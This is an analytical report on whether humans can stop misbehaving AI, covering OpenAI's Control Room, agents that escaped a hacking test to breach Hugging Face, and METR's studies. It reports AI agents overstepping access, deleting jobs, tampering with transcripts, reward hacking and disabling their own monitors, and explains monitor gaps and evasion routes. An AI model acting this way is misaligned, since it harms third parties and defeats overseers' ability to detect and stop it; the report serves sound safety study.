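Nvidia rejected built-in shutdown in an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip is a permanent flaw and a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found weaknesses in that chip. Reber did not object to optional tools that the owner controls, such as software for wiping a lost phone. Nvidia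 also had a commercial motive, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in chips it sold in China.

Reber's technical point is sound, and the common-cause formula shows why. If one secret key signs every authorization, every licensed chip depends on that key. A thief could use it to keep a rogue AI's chips running, and might be able to shut down everyone else's. Requiring signatures from several independent authorities would reduce the danger. The objection is strongest when a licence is the only off switch. It is weaker when the licence is added to breakers, because a stolen key wouldn't stop a technician from switching off the breakers by hand, though a thief could still cause a mass shutdown.

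The licence also needs wide adoption, because chips without the mechanism would be unaffected. According to Axios, the think tank says that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips include it. Hardware mechanisms are at low readiness, so the licence is a long-term project, while manual disconnection is available now.

### OpenAI's half hour

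A technician may take many minutes to reach a breaker panel, and AI agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents attacked Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms. The rule applies to the most severe alerts, and the monitor pages staff about these at any hour.

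Fortune reports that the monitoring tools may take up to another 30 minutes to issue the alert after detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone has to act. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond quickly. With other new tools, responders could halt every job of a given kind across the company. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe issues, which would remove the human decision in those cases.

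The incident of September 20, 2026, in which a model in training got past its internet restrictions, shows why the company wants this. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run didn't stop automatically as staff had expected, and they were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Detection worked well, but the shutdown was delayed, partly because people weren't sure what the automation would do.

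In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that decides whether each research job may keep using a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. A new job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an ID number. The job attaches this number to every request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job is still authorized. Once a person or a monitor marks the job as stopped, the engine refuses its requests.

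As in the refinery, the job has no part in its own shutdown, so it doesn't matter whether it would obey an order. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI chose the inference layer because research code belongs to many teams and changes often, while the engines share a few uniform code paths. Control Room also follows the refinery's logic by failing closed, so the engines refuse all requests if the service goes down. The Insider, a Russian news site, adds in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that at launch this applied to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days.

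A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines store each permission briefly to cope with the volume of requests. The stored permission works like a chip licence with a 35-second term. At 50 tokens a second, an agent could write about 1,750 more tokens before losing access, which is enough for a short program. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which was most of the delay in September.

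Control Room leaves several gaps. The job's own code keeps running after the model stops producing output, so a script that an agent had already written could go on deleting or copying files. Control Room also wouldn't stop a copy of the model running on an engine that never checks with it, though The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. Failing closed protects against a service that gives no answer, but not against one that an intruder has altered to answer yes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on false alarms or how often it has used the system.

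### An AI in charge of the switch

The monitor that can order Control Room to stop a job is itself an AI model. This makes shutdown faster, but it puts an AI back into the shutdown path, and the monitor might fail for the same reasons as the system it is supposed to stop.

One possible shared weakness is the chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text isn't always an accurate record of what a model is trying to do, Fortune reports. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

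OpenAI has added other kinds of evidence. According to Business Today, probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity, then other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and finally agents investigate the full transcript. The probes don't depend on what the model writes, so they may catch what the reviewers miss. But reviewers trained by the same company on similar data could share the blind spots of the model they review. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment, models even protected other models from shutdown. In October 2026, OpenAI agents switched off or removed their own monitoring during coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

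The monitor is less dangerous if it can stop a job but cannot restart one, or block or delay a person's order. People could still do both. A faulty monitor could then do harm only by stopping jobs unnecessarily or by failing to act when it should. Unnecessary stops in a research lab waste computing time, which is tolerable, but in a hospital or a power grid they could endanger lives. An AI that could halt such services at will would also have considerable leverage. Automatic shutdown therefore suits research and testing better than essential services.

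Missed alarms are harder to fix, because the staff learn about a problem only when the monitor pages them. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of dangerous runs and the staff stop 80 percent of those in time, which is 72 percent of the total. If the monitor could stop runs by itself, it would stop all 90 percent, so requiring human approval makes this system worse. In both cases, the staff can't help with the 10 percent that the monitor misses.

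Now suppose the staff also watch power meters and network traffic on equipment that no AI can alter, and catch 80 percent of dangerous runs without the monitor's help. If their misses are unrelated to the monitor's, only 2 percent of dangerous runs get past both. The real figure would be higher, because an AI that knew about the meters would try to keep its power use and traffic looking normal. But the staff might still catch a run that the monitor missed, which they can't do when every warning comes from the monitor.

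## Whether people notice in time: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents in a hacking test, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was well placed to stop them, because they ran inside its own research systems, no customer relied on them, and it could end the test at any time. Even so, 68 days passed between the agents' first unauthorized message and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

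### The shared server

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the other agents and the open internet. But the sandboxes could all install software from the same internal package server, and that server could reach the internet.

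On May 12, during an earlier training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking others to upload it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had got the server to fetch material from the internet for them.

Tasks without a solution made this worse. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computation than its products allow. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and reach the board.

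### Warnings from May to July

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who later led the security response didn't know what that team had seen, or didn't grasp its importance.

On June 27 a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the alert among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert came two weeks before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

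The next warning came late on July 4, when heavy traffic from the agents brought the package server down. While restoring it on July 5, staff found that someone had gained administrator access, and they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and brought up a clean copy early on July 6. The rebuild also wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The company reported the weakness to the server's manufacturer and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

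The repair failed just after midnight UTC on July 8, when agents reached the internet again through the clean server, 47 hours after it came online. Later that day they built a new message board by a different method.

### From one machine to several clusters

The fullest account of what the agents did next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

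About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work, assigned each other tasks and shared what they learned. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 agents also gained the ability to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within the day. By that afternoon, a defender who had judged the danger by what one agent could do would have badly underestimated it.

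At 16:07 UTC on July 11, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from having access to a single worker (a machine that processes datasets) to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI didn't knowingly stop the attack. Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, ended at the same moment, and the attack lost most of its momentum, apparently through luck. METR thinks some outside process probably killed the agents but doesn't know what it was.

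Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts real security signals from everyday noise. The company ended the intrusion on July 13 by locking the agents out, without knowing whose they were. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC that day, about 46 hours after the first command ran on the company's servers.

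Safety filters on commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's investigators, and other emergency responders should expect the same problem. When the investigators tried to analyze the attack, the filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. They switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which helped them work through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. METR had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI turned them off for the investigation.

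### The alert of July 19

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The decisive alert came on July 19 and had no visible connection to Hugging Face. Agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, and a security tool noticed unusual requests from accounts belonging to the package server. OpenAI's timeline for the following hours, in UTC, shows the agents still gaining ground while staff investigated:

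- 12:03: The security tool raises the alert.
- 14:43: Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- 15:59: Agents break out of a container and take full control of the machine beneath it.
- 16:48: An agent creates an administrator account on the package server.
- 17:34: An agent captures the flag in its assigned task.
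- 17:37: Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.

OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials. If the agents had taken and used them a few hours earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the tool that exposed them, which would have been a common-cause failure.

On July 20 responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible for the attack.

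Finding every copy of the models took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that all work involving the internal model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. Either the July 23 report was incomplete or the July 25 order covered more. In an update dated July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. A day later, staff found another checkpoint from the same family, a saved version of a model that had been getting little traffic, and shut that down too.

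### Eight days against thirteen hours

The dates give these intervals, with the longer ones rounded to whole days:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, May 12 | Decisive alert, July 19 | 68 days |
| Alert after which the test continued, June 27 | Decisive alert, July 19 | 22 days |
| First code run on a Hugging Face server, July 11 | Decisive alert, July 19 | 8 days |
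| Control of one Hugging Face worker | Access to several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Decisive alert, July 19 | Staff begin stopping runs, July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Decisive alert, July 19 | Last known shutdown, July 29 | 10 days |

The 68-day figure somewhat overstates how slow OpenAI was, because it starts with a message requesting a missing file, and nobody would have shut down a research program over that. Counting from May 26, when agents first got onto the internet through the server, gives 54 days. The last 10 days also weren't all spent stopping the attack. Responders stopped the runs that were attacking OpenAI on the first of those days and spent the rest looking for related models.

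The eight days (188 hours) are harder to excuse. They were more than 14 times as long as the agents needed to spread from one worker to several clusters. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days when the alert sounded, so even a perfect response to the alert could not have protected Hugging Face.

Faster shutdown would have helped much less than faster detection. If OpenAI had taken the same five and a half hours between alert and first stop on July 11, it would have needed an alert within about seven hours of the first command to stop the agents before they reached several clusters. With an instant shutdown, the alert could have come as late as 13 hours after the first command. It actually came after eight days, too late for even an instant shutdown to prevent the spread.

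June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert arrived shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI doesn't blame staffing, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### Why nobody joined the signals

OpenAI's staff had most of the facts they needed by early July, but different people held them. One team had seen the message board in May, and in June other staff had traced the network scan to agents using it. But the leaders of the July 5 response didn't understand what the board was or why it mattered, so they had no reason to ask whether wiping a server would change how the agents behaved.

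They treated the problem as a software fault and closed the hole within about a day, which was the right response to that fault. But when the tests resumed, the agents had the same kinds of tasks, the same shared server and the same training. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded cheating and probing and that both had become more common, so the agents were likely to behave the same way if they found another hole.

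The signs were probably harder to read because ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, and a network scan looks less alarming during a hacking test than it would elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it may take specialists from several teams. It is now writing clearer rules about who must be told about such incidents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

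OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have connected the facts, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It already used them to read the reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

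### The claim that newer monitoring would have worked

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in.

The claim is retrospective, and it comes from the company that built the monitor. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned about the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this sort of behavior. If the deployed system includes those improvements, catching the same behavior in old records is an easy test, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have had to handle that week. METR's investigation didn't cover the question.

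The claim has some support. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task. A monitor can detect an attack more easily by reading such text than by inferring it from network traffic.

Whether an early page would have prevented the break-in also depends on how staff would have responded. On June 27 staff received a correct alert, investigated, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule addresses this problem by making a pause the default.

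### Limits of the incident as a test

The agents were trying to pass an exam, and nobody has shown that they were resisting shutdown. Accounts differ on what they wanted from Hugging Face. The company believed that they had come to steal the answers. METR found that they already had a way to produce the flags, which they had developed in less than four hours (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its flag.

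When Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, the remaining agents did little to resist. METR quotes the reasoning of two that decided to wait, including one that thought the service might be down for maintenance. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked. An AI determined to keep its access would presumably have prepared for being cut off.

The agents did try to falsify records, however. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent made a transcript differ from what had happened. The cases METR found were small trials in which the agents reasoned about the automatic scorer, not human readers. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

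OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, the standard instructions and software from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would do this. It is more informative about internal testing, where companies will keep running their newest models with fewer restrictions.

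Outsiders have confirmed only part of what happened. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events up to July 13 and to the agents' behavior. The investigation did not cover detection, safeguards or the company's response, so the account of who noticed what, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. That model made mistakes and had taken part in the attack. It might also have misled the investigators, although they found no case in which it did.

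### What the four views can take from it

The way the incident ended gives some support to the view that AI's dependence on human-owned hardware protects us. The models ran on OpenAI's systems, so once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could halt the test, the training runs and finally the whole model family. No published account describes agents copying a model's weights to machines elsewhere. But this dependence gave no warning, because the people who kept OpenAI's servers running had no way of knowing what the models were doing.

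The incident gives mixed support to the view that a capable AI would block a shutdown before anyone attempted it. The agents got around a repair within two days, obtained credentials for a monitoring tool and learned to falsify records, all of which would help an AI that wanted to survive. But they showed no sign of using these abilities to keep themselves running, and they carelessly crashed the server they relied on. One of the investigators argues in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack is a major warning shot and might be the last. A more careful system would not have caused the July 4 outage. It might also have left OpenAI's own network alone after July 13, which would have prevented the July 19 alert. OpenAI would then have depended on Hugging Face to trace the attack. Hugging Face might well have done so, because its investigation had turned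 up the address of OpenAI's package server.

The decision of June 27 and the restart on July 7 are evidence for the view that people would fail to use a working switch. But fear of losing too much by stopping doesn't explain either very well, since little is lost by pausing an internal test. Staff seem to have let the runs go on because they misjudged the danger, and once they saw it clearly they accepted the larger loss of pausing training. Better information might have been enough to make them stop the runs sooner.

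The engineering view gains the most practical support, because much of the failure ran through one shared component, the package server. The agents used it to meet and to reach the internet, and rebuilding it did not change that. OpenAI eventually removed it from the research sandboxes. Engineers would also have to plan for what a stopped model leaves behind. In a separate test on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access.

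## How much AI agents already run, and what they could keep running

The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole most of the access they used. Companies also give agents access on purpose, to write software, investigate faults and manage jobs on the clusters where AI models run. An agent with such access could interfere with a shutdown or run its own programs without approval.

### What software does in a data center today

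Data centers relied on automation long before language models, and much of it still follows fixed rules or statistics learned from past measurements. A scheduler of this kind can fail, but it doesn't make plans. A language-model agent writes its own commands and may pursue a task in a way nobody expected. The harm it could do depends on whether it only advises people or can act without their approval. Companies publish little about this, and some of the best accounts are several years old.

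Schedulers have wide powers. In a 2015 paper, Google engineers described Borg, the company's cluster-management software. A later Google system, Autopilot, uses machine learning to decide how much processor time and memory each job gets, and by 2020 the jobs it managed accounted for over 48 percent of Google's computing use. Both systems act without human approval, and neither contained a language model when Google described it. Google also forecasts each cluster's demand a day ahead and sets hourly limits that delay less urgent work. People still decide whether to build more capacity.

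Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centers, and human operators applied them. By 2018 the system controlled the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best ones within safety limits. The data center's own control system, which the AI didn't run, checked each choice again before applying it, and operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time.

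Language models have a larger role in incident response, mostly as advisers. In 2024 Meta described a tool that looks for the software change that caused a fault. Ordinary search rules narrow thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, and a language model then ranks them until five remain. In tests on past incidents, the tool identified the cause at the start of an investigation 42 percent of the time. Engineers still made the repair. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which companies can use on their own cloud systems, has a setting that lets the customer choose whether it carries out a repair itself or proposes one and waits for approval.

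Security monitoring depends on language models even more. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, describes how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Language models check part of the internal traffic, another stage removes false alarms, and about 50 agent records a week reach human researchers. OpenAI's monitor can also have Control Room cut off a job. Companies use AI for this work because agents do too much, too fast, for people to follow in detail, as METR's president Chris Painter told a Senate subcommittee (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

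In these accounts, conventional software takes most of the actions, and language models mainly advise. But an agent that can log in to a scheduler can use the scheduler's powers, and two incidents show what can happen when an agent has permission to delete things.

### The AWS interruption

Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. According to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, which relays the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

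Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says that computing, storage and databases kept working, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It calls the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". It blames a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that was too broad, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, an Amazon spokesperson says the cause was "user error".

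Amazon and the newspaper disagree only in part about the cause. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, and the newspaper's account is compatible with permissions that were too broad. An agent can choose a destructive action that a badly configured role then allows. AWS treated the deletion as an authorized command, so Kiro didn't have to break into anything.

Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems, the ones that serve customers. Because the review comes before the action, it would help against a misbehaving agent as well as a careless engineer. But agents can make far more requests than people can review. If the company responds by approving routine requests automatically, reviewers will no longer see them.

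Automation without AI can do more damage than this. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions an earlier outage that Amazon blamed on a bug in automation software. In October 2025, two copies of a program that updates internet addresses interfered with each other and left a major database service without an address. Staff had to restore the address by hand, and Amazon then switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the bug. Staff were able to do this because the program had no way to stop them.

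### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

A case at Anthropic bears more directly on shutdown, because the agent was working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave the agent an open-ended task there. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs.

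Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agents from running without permission checks. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

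Canceling a job is also how an operator would stop a rogue AI at the software level. An agent with the same permission could cancel the program that monitors it, if that program runs as a job on the same cluster. It could also make a shutdown harder by destroying the records of who owns each job. Nothing in the published account suggests Anthropic's agent tried either. The incident shows how much authority an agent can get through ordinary neglect, even at a company that pays more attention than most to this danger.

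### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, examines whether agents could secretly start programs and keep them running. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote the public report, in which it could disclose only the non-public details that the companies had approved.

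METR assessed each company's whole use of AI because models can cause harm before release or without ever being released. Anthropic's August report mentions a model that only the company's staff will use (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

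To assess what agents could do, METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about work at the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if checking the work took little effort. For example, they could recreate a complex program without seeing its code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which they would need to keep running while a company searched for them.

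On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 documented incidents in the report, including escapes from test environments and faked results. In one, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. The 44 incidents came from public documents, private disclosures by the companies and METR's own tests, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations,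 which would include many of the shutdown experiments described earlier.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of bad behavior but varied in quality. A METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but had planned the attacks in private. METR thinks Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. An AI agent would have to do most of that planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

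### What "robust" means

METR judged that agents plausibly had everything they needed to start a small rogue deployment, such as a few agents running on company machines that nobody had assigned to them. The agents' coding skill, their willingness to exceed instructions, and the gaps in monitoring support this judgment.

To count as highly robust, a rogue deployment would have to withstand a determined response. METR describes two: an active company investigation, from which a deployment of significant scale would have to stay hidden, and a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could not have withstood either, based on their weakness at stealth and strategy and their need to write down their reasoning on hard problems.

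Both tests assume that the company has noticed something and decided to act, so they provide little evidence about how long a deployment could run before that. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, ended days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents. A rogue deployment that does its damage in a week doesn't need to be robust in METR's sense.

A simple calculation shows why a large or long-lasting deployment is still harder to hide than a single bad act. Suppose a monitor checks a random 1 percent of agents' actions and recognizes every harmful one it checks. If agents take k harmful actions, the chance that it catches at least one is

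1 − 0.99^k.

If monitoring has an independent 1 percent chance of catching each action, its chance of catching at least one is 63 percent over 100 actions and over 99 percent over 500. A deployment that had to keep itself running for weeks might take thousands of actions, so even light monitoring would probably expose it, but would probably miss a single mass deletion.

The formula fails if the agents act where the monitor never checks. This was true of Anthropic's agent on the sensitive cluster, and a thousand more actions there would have raised no alarm. Random sampling also depends on the monitor recognizing harmful actions, which is less likely if the agents split a harmful plan into steps that each look normal.

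OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents also had gaps. In October, METR estimated that 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. It also found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched them, but METR hasn't checked (CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*).

METR didn't expect its conclusion about early 2026 to hold for long. Part of its evidence has already weakened, given the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist about relying on models' written reasoning.

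### Harm without a rogue deployment

METR's conclusion covers only agents that run without human knowledge or permission. An agent with permission to run can also weaken human control by deliberately doing its assigned task badly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of a model that alters some numbers, hides inconvenient results or leads researchers toward unproductive ideas. If a company asked such a model to test its shutdown software, the model could falsely report that the software worked, and the company might not discover the fault until an emergency.

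Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists eight separate pathways to harm. One is "persistent rogue internal deployment". Others include deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code that would help future models, and corrupted training data. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, covers both rogue internal deployments and a model that copies itself out of the company to operate on its own. Cutting power at the company would not stop a copy that had escaped.

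In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The main reason, ai.rud.is reports, was a British government test in which models without their normal safeguards took unauthorized actions against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

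Outside checks on these judgments have been limited. METR's pilot let a company withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, so the public can't tell whether another company took part and dropped out. Participants could redact or anonymize non-public details, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also avoided comparing the companies. METR stands by its findings but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

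Its first review of Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower still and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

METR has since obtained better access. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. It withholds some information, including customer data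 and details of how its models are built.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company study in late 2026. Its reviews that autumn focused on individual companies. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

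### What people still control by hand

People take part in nearly every important decision about a data center, but often only through software. The table separates each decision from whatever carries it out.

| What a person does | What stands between the person and the result |
|---|---|
| Opens a breaker | Nothing, provided no software can close it again |
| Unplugs a network cable | Nothing at that connection, though others may remain |
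| Refuses to pay for a new data center | Little, though software may have produced the forecasts behind the decision |
| Cancels a job | The login system, the scheduler and the network |
| Revokes an agent's credentials | The account system, which may hold other accounts the agent has created |
| Approves a change to a production system | The permission system, and perhaps a summary written by an agent |
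| Approves access to a model's weights, with a second person | The software that enforces the two-person rule |
| Responds to an alert | The monitors that choose which activity to report |

Only the first three controls are ones that agents can't easily take away from people by changing software, but they are crude or slow. The others are faster and more precise, so people use them every day, but their value depends on who can change their software.

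Human approval is the hardest of these to judge. Under Amazon's peer review and Anthropic's two-person rule for model weights, people decide, but software has to enforce the decision. In the case of the deleted jobs, permission checks should have made Anthropic's agents stop for approval, but outdated instructions switched the checks off.

A software safeguard can also stay off for a long time without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against dangerous biological requests were off for the outside contractors who rate its models' answers, ai.rud.is reports. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so about 133 million exchanges passed without a warning. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. No agent caused this failure, but an agent with access to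 such a setting could cause a similar one.

Agents can influence these controls even without permission to operate them, because they write much of the code at AI companies. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80 percent of its code, and OpenAI said it had increased the computing power it uses to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer. Some of that code may end up in schedulers, monitors or account systems. Human review and testing can catch flaws in it, but only if the reviewers understand the code and don't leave the testing to the agents that wrote it.

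A company can still decide which agents have access to its shutdown path. It can let an agent diagnose faults but not restart servers, or write monitoring code but not install it. It can also deny every agent access to the accounts for breakers, management networks and monitoring settings. These restrictions make the agents less useful and leave more work for staff, so managers will be tempted to relax them. They are easiest to keep where agents only advise, as in Meta's search for faulty software changes, because the engineers who make the repairs already have the necessary access.

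## Whether cutting electricity stops a data center

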